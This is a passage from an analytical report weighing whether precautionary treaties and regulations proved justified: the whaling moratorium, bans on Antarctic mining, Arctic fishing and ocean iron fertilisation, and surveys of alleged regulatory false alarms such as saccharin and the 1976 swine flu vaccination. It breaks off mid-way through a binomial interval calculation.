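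In the early 1990s, the best estimate of the Antarctic minke population was 760,000, and supporters of whaling quoted it for years. New surveys then found far fewer, and the Commission withdrew the figure in 2000. Scientists later reanalysed both sets of surveys and produced the two estimates in the table. The ranges overlap, so the apparent fall of 28% may not be real. More minkes may have been inside the pack ice, where survey ships cannot go, during the later surveys, or numbers may have fallen for natural reasons. Japan's research catches, a few hundred a year at the time, were far too small to explain the fall.

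Even by the lower estimate, the population was very large. If all 12,000 whales allowed for 1983 had been Antarctic minkes, the catch would have been 2.3% of that population. A catch of that size needs a firm limit because whales breed slowly, but the population was in no danger of collapsing quickly.

Norway has hunted minke whales commercially in the north-east Atlantic since 1993, which provides a rough test of how commercial hunting affects the population. Its annual quota of 1,400, which whalers seldom fill, is about 1.3% of the latest population estimate. Surveys since 1993 show no steady decline, but their margins of error are wide enough that they could have missed a moderate one.

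### The 1994 catch-limit procedure

After the vote, the Scientific Committee spent about eight years designing a way to set catch limits from poor data. Five scientists or pairs of scientists developed rival versions, and in 1991 the committee chose Justin Cooke's, though a minority dissented. The Commission accepted the complete Revised Management Procedure in 1994.

1. Scientists enter at least one survey estimate of the stock, with its margin of error, and all known past catches by year. They do not need data on age or pregnancy.
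2. A simple population model finds which original sizes and breeding rates fit these data.
3. For each plausible answer, a formula gives a catch limit. In Cooke's original version it was N × 3r × (D − 0.5), where N is the number of whales alive, r is the highest share of them that whalers could take sustainably, and D is the fraction of the original stock that remains. If D is 0.5 or less, the limit is zero.
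4. The procedure weighs these limits by their probability and picks one near the middle. Imprecise surveys tend to leave more of the possible limits at zero, which pulls the middle down.
5. Scientists recalculate the limit as new surveys come in. If ten years pass without one, the limit falls each year by 20% of the recent average catch until it reaches zero.

With 100,000 whales alive and r at 1%, the formula gives a limit of 900 if 80% of the original stock remains and 300 if 60% remains. The Commission made the rule stricter by raising the cut-off from 50% to 54%, and it set a target of 72% of the original stock after a century.

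Whaling countries had once gained from ignorance, because nobody could prove that their catches were too high. The last step of the new procedure also reversed that incentive, since they would have to keep paying for surveys or lose their catch.

Because whales live for decades, the designers could not test such a rule on real ones, so they used simulated populations. Cooke describes the method in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms*. A computer creates a population whose true size is known to the testers but not used by the rule. Each simulated year, the computer generates survey counts and catch records with random errors, applies the rule to them to calculate a catch limit, and removes that many whales. The testers repeated this over a simulated century under many conditions, including false catch records, biased surveys and changes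 in the environment. They kept the version of the rule that protected depleted stocks while still allowing reasonable catches from others.

Simulations can only test for problems that their designers thought to include. But this test was far more demanding than any that earlier whaling rules had faced, and it directly addressed the uncertainty that had justified the moratorium.

### Why no catches followed

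The Commission has never authorised a catch under the procedure. It decided it first needed an inspection scheme to make sure whalers kept to the limits, and a working group began work on one in 1994. Governments argued for twelve years about how many observers to place on ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. Some also did not accept that agreeing on inspections should mean lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed a complete scheme that would have ended the moratorium. The proposal lost by 29 votes to 23, far short of the three-quarters majority it needed, and in 2006 the working group reported an impasse.

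The wording of the 1982 decision made this outcome likely. Catch limits stay at zero until three-quarters of the votes favour another number, so a minority can keep a temporary ban in place indefinitely. According to Goodman, the Commission also told its scientists in 1997 not to apply the procedure to southern minkes, the most numerous stock, unless it asked them to.

### For and against keeping the ban

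Opponents of whaling have a serious reason to insist on inspection, because the 1994 procedure relies on catch records and the Soviet Union had falsified its own on a large scale. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) ordered an investigation of past catch data because of this falsification. As with radioactive waste, a total ban is also easier to police than limited permission. But these concerns support strict inspection more than a permanent ban, and Norway and Iceland hunted outside the Commission's control anyway.

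One objection to commercial whaling is that it is cruel. Icelandic authorities have found that harpooned whales sometimes take up to two hours to die, WAMC reports. Britain opposes commercial whaling as "unnecessarily cruel", according to Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*. If killing whales this way is wrong, it is wrong even when there are half a million of them. Many governments evidently hold this view, but the 1982 text gave a different reason, and the treaty still describes whales as a resource to use. Whaling countries can fairly complain that the Commission adopted the pause for scientific reasons and kept it for moral ones without changing the treaty to say so.

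### Since Japan left

Japan objected to the moratorium in 1982 but withdrew its objection in 1987 and 1988 under American pressure. It then killed whales under permits for scientific research, including in the Antarctic, until it left the Commission in 2019. It now hunts commercially in its own waters, with a limit of 412 whales in 2026. Norway never withdrew its objection, so the ban does not bind it. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

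According to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026), Iceland's government plans to introduce a permanent whaling ban in February 2027. The article also reports that Icelandic whalers had caught 80 fin whales by 9 September 2026, out of a quota of 150. At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a way to resume commercial whaling. Supporters withdrew the proposal on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

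Demand for whale meat has fallen sharply. Japanese people ate about 200,000 tonnes a year in the 1960s and eat about 5,000 now. Iceland cancelled its 2024 and 2025 hunts partly because too few people wanted the meat, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Commercial whaling would therefore probably have shrunk without the moratorium, though more slowly.

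### The verdict on whaling

Commercial whaling was a real hazard, proved many times over before 1982.

Whaling had drastically reduced blue, fin and humpback whale populations. The stocks that whalers could still hunt legally in 1982 were generally less depleted, but their condition varied widely, from depleted local stocks to Antarctic minkes numbering in the hundreds of thousands.

The moratorium was reasonably proportionate to the danger at first, because nobody could reliably tell a safe catch from a harmful one. It was less proportionate after 1994, because the International Whaling Commission then had a tested procedure that would have kept depleted stocks closed and allowed small catches from plentiful ones.

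The moratorium's cost was modest for the world but fell hardest on a few places, including four Japanese coastal towns. In 1994 the Commission refused their request for 50 minke whales a year, a catch too small to threaten a stock of tens of thousands. As demand fell, the lost catch was probably worth less each decade.

The moratorium was *overbroad*. It covered plentiful minke stocks as well as depleted ones, and the Commission left it unchanged after its scientists had solved most of the problem that prompted it.

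## Bans that cannot yet be judged

Norway kept hunting minke whales after the moratorium, and American farmers kept growing GM crops while Europe waited, so researchers could study the effects of both. Other agreements stopped an activity before anyone had tried it on a large scale, so nobody has seen whether it would cause harm. For that reason, this report does not judge four of them: a ban on mining in Antarctica, a halt to fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, limits on fertilising the sea with iron, and a decision against geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate.

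### Mining in Antarctica

In 1988 the countries that manage Antarctica agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France then refused to sign it, and in 1991 governments adopted the Madrid Protocol instead. Its Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

Governments feared oil spills in particular. In January 1989 the Argentine supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground near an American research station and spilled roughly 600,000 litres of fuel, which killed seabirds and limpets nearby. The wreck showed that spills can do local damage in Antarctica, but it did not show how often an oil field would spill oil or how far the damage would spread.

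Geologists have since learned little about how a mine would affect Antarctica, because nobody has opened one. They know of coal in the Transantarctic Mountains and iron ore in the Prince Charles Mountains, but nobody has shown that any deposit would be worth extracting from a continent almost entirely under ice. If mining would never have been profitable, the ban has prevented almost nothing, with almost no lost income.

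The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, although news reports often say that it expires in 2048. Before 2048, lifting it requires the agreement of every country with a vote on Antarctic matters. From 2048, any of these countries can call a review conference, which can propose a change by a majority vote that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. All 26 must then ratify the change, and a binding system for regulating mining must already be in force. Like the 25-year review of radioactive waste dumping, this procedure strongly favours keeping the ban.

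The research exception lets geologists keep working, but it is hard to police. A seismic survey of the seabed produces the same data whether it is meant to study the ice sheet's history or to look for oil, which is why Russian surveys have aroused suspicion.

### Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean

The high seas around the North Pole cover 2.8 million square kilometres. Thick ice used to keep fishing boats out, but in some recent summers as much as 40% of the area has been open water. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union, including all the powers likely to fish there, signed an agreement to keep commercial fleets out until scientists know enough to manage a fishery.

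They had seen what could happen without a ban. In the 1980s, fleets from several countries fished for pollock in the high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea. The catch fell from about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 to about 10,000 in 1992, and the stock has not recovered enough to reopen the fishery.

Scientists aboard a German icebreaker that drifted across the Arctic with the ice in 2019 and 2020 found a thin layer of small fish and squid and caught a few Atlantic cod. These are probably too few fish to support a fishery. Fleets might therefore have stayed away even without an agreement, or just a few boats might have emptied the area.

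The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement requires its parties to run a joint scientific programme and allows exploratory fishing under agreed rules. It entered into force in June 2021 for 16 years, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. A single government can therefore end it by objecting to an extension, whereas no single government can end the whaling moratorium. Of the four agreements, this one seems the most likely to produce the evidence needed to judge it.

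### Fertilising the ocean with iron

In roughly a third of the ocean, mainly around Antarctica and in parts of the Pacific, plankton have plenty of nitrate and phosphate but too little iron. Adding a small amount of iron makes them multiply and take up carbon dioxide. If the dead plankton sink deep enough, their carbon stays out of the air for decades or centuries. By 2007 companies hoped to sell iron fertilization as a way to offset emissions.

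IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists toxic algal blooms, loss of oxygen and shifts in species among the possible harms. *Geoengineering*, a chapter by Blackford, Alemu and colleagues in the UN's latest assessment of the oceans, adds that fertilisation may reduce the amount of marine life in the tropics, where many people depend on fishing.

Between 1993 and 2009, researchers ran 13 small experiments in the open ocean. Typically, a ship spread dissolved iron sulphate over a patch of 25 to 300 square kilometres, along with a harmless gas that let the crew find the same water again. For a few weeks, the team measured plankton, nutrients, dissolved carbon dioxide and sinking particles.

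The iron nearly always produced a bloom, but the carbon often did not sink. The best result came from EIFEX, a 2004 experiment in an eddy near Antarctica. Victor Smetacek and colleagues reported in 2012 that at least half of the bloom sank below 1,000 metres. They had followed it for five weeks, until it died, which most teams had not done. In LOHAFEX, a 2009 experiment, an Indian and German team fertilised 300 square kilometres of the South Atlantic. The water contained too little silicon for diatoms, the algae that had sunk in 2004, to build their shells. Small crustaceans ate much of the bloom, and little carbon reached the deep ocean. Blackford and colleagues conclude that iron promotes plankton growth, but that scientists have not generally seen more carbon reach the deep ocean.

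The experiments could not test the most serious fear, that fertilised plankton would use up nutrients that currents now carry to fisheries elsewhere. Suppose the plankton in a patch of 300 square kilometres use half the nitrate in the surface water, and currents later mix that water evenly through a region of 3 million square kilometres. Nitrate across the region falls by 0.005%, far too little to detect. If a company fertilised a third of the region in the same way, nitrate would fall by about 17%. The loss might also take decades to reach the tropics, and no experiment lasted more than about six weeks.

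Iron washes naturally into the sea around the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, which provides some evidence on a larger scale. Raymond Pollard and colleagues found in 2009 that two to three times as much carbon reached the deep sea there as in iron-poor water nearby. This supports the idea that iron can move carbon downwards, but it does not show how fertilising much of the Southern Ocean at once would affect distant fisheries. The main evidence on that still comes from computer models.

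### How the research exemption works

The parties to the London dumping treaties, who had banned the dumping of radioactive waste in 1993, agreed in 2008 that the treaties cover ocean fertilisation. Under their resolution, as IMO summarises it, fertilisation should not be allowed unless it is "legitimate scientific research". In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding what counts as such research.

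A private project in 2012 showed why governments wanted binding rules. A company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off Canada's Pacific coast, hoping to increase the salmon catch and sell carbon credits. Alaska's pink salmon catch reached a record the next year, but salmon numbers vary widely even without added iron, and the project lacked a good enough comparison to show whether the iron had helped.

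In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, the stricter of the two treaties, adopted an amendment that would make the limits binding. It would bar states from allowing the marine geoengineering methods listed in an annex, except where the annex permits them. The annex so far lists only ocean fertilisation, which states could permit only for research, but the parties can add other methods. IMO calls the annex a "positive list" of permitted methods, which is misleading because the only method listed is prohibited outside research.

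The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the Protocol's parties. IMO's *46th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention* (2024) gives the number of parties as 55, so 37 must accept it. By 2025 only nine countries had. The resolutions of 2008 and 2010 therefore still apply. They are not binding, though some countries have put limits into national law. According to OSPAR's *Feeder Report 2026* (2026), Germany prohibits all marine geoengineering except fertilisation research, and is revising its law to allow research on other methods.

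Both the 2010 framework and the amendment allow research only after an assessment of its purpose and risks. The most difficult criterion is the amendment's rule that economic interests must not influence an experiment and nobody may profit directly from it. The rule keeps companies from presenting a commercial operation as a study. But OSPAR counts more than fifty start-ups trying to use the ocean to remove carbon dioxide, and some sell carbon credits before they have shown that their method works. If those sales count as profiting directly, the rule excludes many of the people most willing to pay for a trial. According to IMO's 2025 *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the parties were still trying to agree on what the rule means.

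Another problem is that a trial large enough to reveal effects on distant fisheries would itself be the large-scale use that the parties want to prevent. Researchers can get some of the evidence from a series of larger patches, following each for longer and comparing the results with model predictions. But after 2009, no research team repeated an open-ocean iron experiment of that size for more than a decade. The rules were probably only one reason, since the results had been disappointing and ship time is expensive.

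### The treaty parties' decisions in 2025 and 2026

Interest has moved from iron to other methods. In 2024 the parties gave priority to adding alkaline substances to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, sinking seaweed or crop waste, covering the sea surface with reflective material, and spraying salt into clouds to brighten them. At their 2025 meeting they noted the growing number of projects, including commercial ones, and planned to consider which of these methods to add to the amendment's list.

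The parties met again in London from 5 to 9 October 2026 and adopted frameworks for assessing research on ocean fertilisation, alkaline substances and the sinking of biomass, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). A government first checks that a proposal has a legitimate scientific purpose, then assesses its environmental effects and how the researchers will manage the risks. It also reviews the results of any project it approves. Researchers must arrange peer review, consult the people affected, monitor the site and report openly. Governments can revisit an assessment when new information appears.

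The frameworks make it easier to tell an acceptable experiment from an unacceptable one, but La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) stresses that they are not a general licence for commercial projects. The parties want more research before they consider anything larger. In 2025 they were also drafting a framework for reflective materials, but it was not among the three they adopted.

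### Geoengineering and the biodiversity convention

The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include almost every country but not the United States, also addressed ocean fertilisation in 2008. Their decision, quoted by the campaign organisation ETC Group (2024), asked governments to prevent it until there was "an adequate scientific basis" and an effective system of control. It exempted only small studies in coastal waters, although most iron-poor waters are in the open ocean. LOHAFEX therefore caused a dispute within the German government, which halted the experiment for some weeks before letting it proceed.

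In 2010 Decision X/33 extended the same approach to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. It replaced the coastal limit with an exception for small studies in a "controlled setting", if they are needed to gather specific data and the researchers assess the possible effects first. The decision does not define "controlled setting", so people disagree about whether any outdoor experiment qualifies. It is non-binding guidance that governments agreed to consider.

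The most disputed proposal is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the earth by blocking some sunlight. Critics fear that this would change rainfall, damage ozone and cause rapid warming if the spraying suddenly stopped. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had a similar effect, cooling the world by about half a degree for a year or two. It confirms that particles cool the climate, but a single pulse is weak evidence of what decades of continuous spraying would do.

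Research can be formally permitted and still not happen. Harvard scientists planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they called off a first flight in Sweden, meant only to test the equipment, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Beyond the risk of the flight itself, opponents worried mainly that research, even if physically harmless, might make deployment more likely and weaken efforts to cut emissions.

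### What unjudged cases do to a track record

Anyone calculating how often precautionary treaties prove right has to decide whether and how to count bans that cannot yet be judged. That decision can affect the result more than the verdicts on all the other treaties.

Suppose governments have adopted 20 treaties, and the hazard was real in 10 of them. Researchers confirm 8 of the real hazards but clear only 3 of the 10 harmless activities, because ruling out a harm often takes more evidence than finding one. The remaining 9 treaties, 2 against real hazards and 7 against harmless activities, stay unjudged.

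| Treatment of the 9 unjudged treaties | Treaties counted as right | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Count them all as right | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Count them all as wrong | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Count them correctly, if anyone could | 10 of 20 | 50% |

An estimate of how reliable early action was can safely leave out the treaties that cannot yet be judged only if they resemble the judged ones. Here they do not, so leaving them out makes early action look much more reliable than it was. Requiring high confidence before calling a restriction a false positive can cause this, because restrictions on harmless activities then tend to go unjudged.

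The apparent success rate can also be too low, because successful bans leave researchers less harm to find. If researchers had confirmed only 4 of the 10 real hazards and cleared 7 of the 10 harmless activities, 11 treaties would again be judged and 9 unjudged. The apparent success rate would be 4 in 11, or 36%, although the true rate would still be 50%.

The four agreements do not show which error is larger. Antarctic mining might have been harmful, harmless or simply unprofitable, and iron fertilisation might have damaged fisheries or failed before anyone used it on a significant scale. A success rate for precautionary treaties therefore means little without the number of cases that cannot yet be judged.

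## Surveys of alleged false alarms

Six treaties are too few to show how often early action turns out to be a mistake. Researchers have examined larger numbers of cases, mostly domestic rules on food, medicines and chemicals. In the best-known survey, the researchers judged only 4 of 88 alleged false alarms to be false positives, and concluded that fear of false positives is no argument against precaution. The 88 cases cannot support such a broad conclusion, because most of them came from lists that critics of regulation had drawn up to support their argument.

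### How the survey worked

While preparing its 2001 collection of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautionary action that had proved unnecessary, but received none that it considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more thoroughly for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They checked the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Four critical works supplied most of these. One of them, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, is a source for 28.

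The researchers counted a case as a false positive if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence cleared the activity with "high confidence". They took this to mean at least 67% confidence, following a scale that climate scientists use. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, and otherwise on national reviews. They read individual studies only if there were no reviews. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim of a false positive.

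The second condition is hard to meet because scientists rarely declare anything harmless. At the time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

In their 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner list the verdict on every case. Adding up their list gives these totals:

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
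|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The hazard exists and people or wildlife are exposed to it | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The activity also posed a hazard that critics had left out | 7 | Nuclear power |
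| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Both conditions are met | 4 | Saccharin |

Counting only scares that led to government action excludes some harmful ones. Vaccination rates in Britain fell after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner note that the long halt in building American nuclear plants could be discounted because it existed only in practice. By that reasoning, Europe's unwritten moratorium on genetically modified crops might not count as regulation either.

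### Blight, saccharin and irradiated food

Southern corn leaf blight is a fungus that destroyed much of the American maize crop in 1970. The US Department of Agriculture decided to have more maize planted in 1971 in case the blight came back. It returned but caused much less damage, probably because the weather was different.

In 1977, the United States required a warning label on products containing the artificial sweetener saccharin, after it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later established, with a few dissenters, that saccharin does not affect humans in the same way.

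Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The FDA approved no new uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner call the case a false alarm only for consumers, since they could not rule out risks to the workers who irradiate the food.

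The fourth false positive was the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu. Like the extra maize planting, it was a preparation for a natural threat, not a restriction on anyone's activity. If only restrictions count, as they do for the treaties, the number of false positives falls from four to two.

### The swine flu that did not return

In January 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. They had a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as scientists knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

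A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials thought this would be too slow. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began. Two small studies, one of six British volunteers and one of monkeys, then suggested that the new virus caused only mild illness, but the programme went ahead.

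About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when the government suspended the programme in December, and the flu epidemic never came. Some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million among everyone else. At those rates, 40 million people would have 200 to 400 cases instead of fewer than 40.

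Federal and local governments spent about $125 million on the vaccination. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and fighting and settling them probably cost another $100 million. By comparison, the flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, spending $225 million was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 6%. If it could have prevented only half, the threshold was about 12%. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability, but what scientists believed in March 1976 easily justified a figure that high.

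Vaccination was therefore a reasonable risk that turned out badly. The decision not to stockpile is harder to defend, particularly after the two studies. A stockpile would have cost almost as much to produce, but it would have spared people most of the side effects and the government most of the lawsuits. However, it would have carried a real risk of starting vaccination too late.

### Were the real risks real?

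Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of counting false positives but argued that Hansen and his colleagues had classed highly uncertain risks as real. In some cases their evidence was a statistical association that might not reflect cause and effect. In others they had treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement. Such criteria can make even a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the survey found so few false positives.

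Hansen and Tickner accept that classifying the cases involves some subjective judgement, and that other researchers might find a somewhat different number of false positives. They have published their criteria so that others can repeat the analysis. Because they examined so many cases, they are confident that genuine false positives are a small minority.

One of Cox's examples involves children assumed to swallow soil contaminated with dioxin, a highly toxic industrial by-product. The description matches Times Beach, Missouri, which Hansen and Tickner list as a real risk. In the 1970s, a contractor trying to keep down dust sprayed the town's dirt roads with waste oil that contained dioxin. In 1983 the federal government bought out the town for more than $30 million, and over 2,000 people moved away.

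Health officials considered one part of dioxin per billion in residential soil a cause for concern. They based this level on cancers in rats and assumed that a small child might swallow up to 10 grams of soil a day. Later measurements put the usual amount well below one gram. But some roads in Times Beach had about 100 times the level of concern, so children who often played on them could still have received a worrying dose. In 1991 Vernon Houk, the official who had recommended the evacuation, said it now looked unnecessary. In 1997 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the most toxic dioxin as a cause of cancer in humans.

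Cox is right that "real risk" is too strong a label for Times Beach. Dioxin is dangerous and the residents were exposed to it, which is enough for the category but does not show that their risk was large or that everyone had to leave. Hansen and Tickner are also right that Times Beach is not a false positive, because nobody has shown with high confidence that the residents were safe. It belongs with the undecided cases or, if cleaning up the roads would have been enough, with the overbroad restrictions. Reclassifying it would leave 27 real risks and the same four false positives. If most of Cox's other examples are similar, his objection makes the survey's findings less certain but adds few proven false positives.

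Some of the undecided cases are more likely to be false alarms. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969 after rats developed bladder tumours. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence did not show that cyclamate by itself causes cancer, and Europe allows it. The evidence on saccharin is similar, yet Hansen and Tickner class cyclamate as undecided, along with genetically modified crops. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, attacked their classification of the crops in an article published by Cambridge Network, and called the 67% threshold a subjective judgement. Its criticism about the crops is fair as far as food safety is concerned.

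### Four out of how many?

The share of false positives depends heavily on which of the 88 cases one counts.

| Cases counted | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All alleged false alarms | 4 of 88 | 4.5% |
| All except the unregulated alarms | 4 of 77 | 5.2% |
| Only real risks and false positives | 4 of 32 | 12.5% |
| The same, if half the real risks are undecided | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Real risks and false positives, if every undecided case is a false positive | 36 of 64 | 56% |

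The third row comes closest to the share of mistakes among the regulated cases that scientists have settled. Its denominator is still too large because it includes some real risks that were never regulated as an activity. For example, a high blood level of the amino acid homocysteine is not something a government could ban. The last row shows how much the 32 undecided cases could matter, though it is an extreme that nobody defends.

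None of these percentages is the false-positive rate of precautionary action. To calculate that rate, researchers would need a representative sample of precautionary measures, including the many that no critic attacked. Suppose a government has taken 1,000 precautionary measures, and critics' lists contain four proven mistakes. The rate is 0.4% if the critics have found every mistake, but if they have found only one in fifty, there are 200 mistakes and the rate is 20%.

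Critics may have missed many false alarms. A company that abandons a harmless product after a regulator objects may never learn that it was harmless, and its would-be customers do not know what they have lost. But the critics were looking for the most embarrassing examples they could find, and they produced few clear ones, which is some evidence that notorious mistakes are rare.

Hansen and Tickner also write that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. But the European Environment Agency selected most of its false-negative cases because governments had ignored the warnings. Comparing those cases with a collection of alleged overreactions cannot show which kind of error is more common.

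Applying the survey to future policy is also risky. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives are rare partly because regulators already work hard to avoid them, and because courts and cost-benefit reviews slow regulation. If that is true, the low number reflects how cautiously governments have used precaution. Governments that acted on weaker evidence would make more mistakes, although the policy could still be worthwhile, as in the invented example of the solvent.

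### Counting warnings instead

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, studied public warnings, whether or not governments had acted on them. He judged 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected the cases by 1977, when the outcomes of many were still unknown, so they are a better sample than a list of alleged mistakes.

Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to a review of his book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings based on ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own also proved true more often than those that came amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson, whose warning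 about the pesticide DDT was probably the most influential of all, was a writer who did not work at a research institution.

Mazur's finding that 42% of warnings proved false is compatible with Hansen and Tickner's 4.5% rate of false positives, because governments do not act on every warning. If they choose which warnings to act on better than chance, their rate of false positives should be lower than the rate of false warnings. Mazur's figure is also imprecise. Even if his 31 warnings were a random sample, the true share of false ones could be anywhere from about 25% to 61%. They were not random, and the original collection had more than 40 cases, according to Grantome, so the result also depends on which cases he left out.

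The two surveys overlap. Hansen and Tickner name Mazur as a source for seven of their 88 cases, but accept none of the seven as a false positive. One is the cranberry scare of 1959, when American officials warned shortly before Thanksgiving that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that caused thyroid tumours in rats. The review of Mazur's book calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved. Nobody has shown that the cranberries hurt anyone, but it would be very difficult to prove that they did not, so the verdict depends on whether calling something a false alarm requires evidence of safety or only a lack of evidence of harm.

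### A random sample of risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) dealt with the sampling problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They combined hundreds of published lists into one list of 2,878 distinct risks and picked 100 at random. They then judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004.

They were testing a popular belief that the United States was more precautionary than Europe until about 1990 and less precautionary afterwards. The political scientist David Vogel had found this reversal in several prominent cases. In the random sample, Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, and the average difference over the whole period was close to zero. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) point out in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that only five of the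 100 risks showed the full reversal. They think Vogel's descriptions of his cases were mostly accurate, but that the cases were not typical. The same could be true of the 88 alleged false alarms.

The random sample has its own weaknesses. Hammitt and colleagues found no information on regulation for 12 of the risks and scored these as ties. They also took most of their lists of risks from academic studies, so risks that scholars ignored are missing. Above all, they compared only how strict the rules were. They did not measure how large each risk was, whether the rules worked, or how much scientists knew when governments adopted them, so their results do not provide a false-positive rate.

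Nobody seems to have published a new count of false positives since 2013. In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined whether officials had used the principle consistently in 15 European Union laws and court rulings, but did not assess whether the hazards were real. They found that lawmakers did not consistently follow the European Commission's own guidance, while courts more often required plausible evidence of a hazard. This complicates any future count, because an average over all "precautionary" measures would mix rules based on good evidence with rules based on very little. Zwanenberg et al. (2025) argue that regulators in many places scrutinise evidence unevenly, in ways that hide opportunities to reduce harm. If so, a survey that looked only for overreactions would miss these lost opportunities, but they did not count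 either kind of error.

A better survey could start from the 2,878 risks. Researchers would draw a random sample, pick out the risks that governments had regulated before scientists agreed, and judge each one on later evidence. They would need a large sample. Suppose a sample of 100 risks included 15 that governments had restricted early and that scientists have since reached agreement on. If three of those were false positives, the estimated false-positive rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 48%.

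## How the cases compare and what mistakes cost

All six regimes that can be judged on later evidence addressed a hazard that was at least partly real. They differ in how large the hazard was and how well the restriction matched it.

| Regime | Was the hazard real? | Was it large? | Did the restriction fit it? | What did it cost? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes, larger than most forecasts | Too weak in 1987, well after the amendments | A few hundred billion dollars over seven decades | Vindicated |
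| High-seas driftnets | Yes | Probably, for one species of dolphin | Reasonably well | Up to $770 million a year, by the Japanese industry's estimate | Vindicated, on thinner evidence |
| Radioactive waste at sea | Yes for sunken reactors, barely for packaged waste | No | Poorly, as protection from radiation | Modest | Overbroad |
| GM crops (European moratorium) | Not for food, yes for weeds and wildlife | Moderate | Poorly | Little in Europe, more where poor countries followed | Overbroad |
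| Acid rain | Yes for lakes, not for most forests | Yes, above all for health | Poorly in 1985, better from 1994 | Billions of dollars a year | Vindicated for partly different reasons |
| Commercial whaling | Yes | Yes for some stocks | Reasonably well until 1994, poorly since | Modest, and highest in a few towns | Overbroad |

### Three or four out of six

By a strict standard, a regime succeeds only if the hazard was real and large and the restrictions were in proportion to it. The regimes for ozone, driftnets and acid rain meet that standard, making three out of six. A lenient standard also counts regimes whose restrictions went too far, as long as the hazard was real and large. Whaling then passes too, which brings the total to four. Radioactive waste and GM crops fail both standards because the hazards were too small.

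Six cases say very little about how often early action succeeds in general. The exact binomial interval shows how little. For four successes in six, its lower end is the success rate p at which four or more successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025

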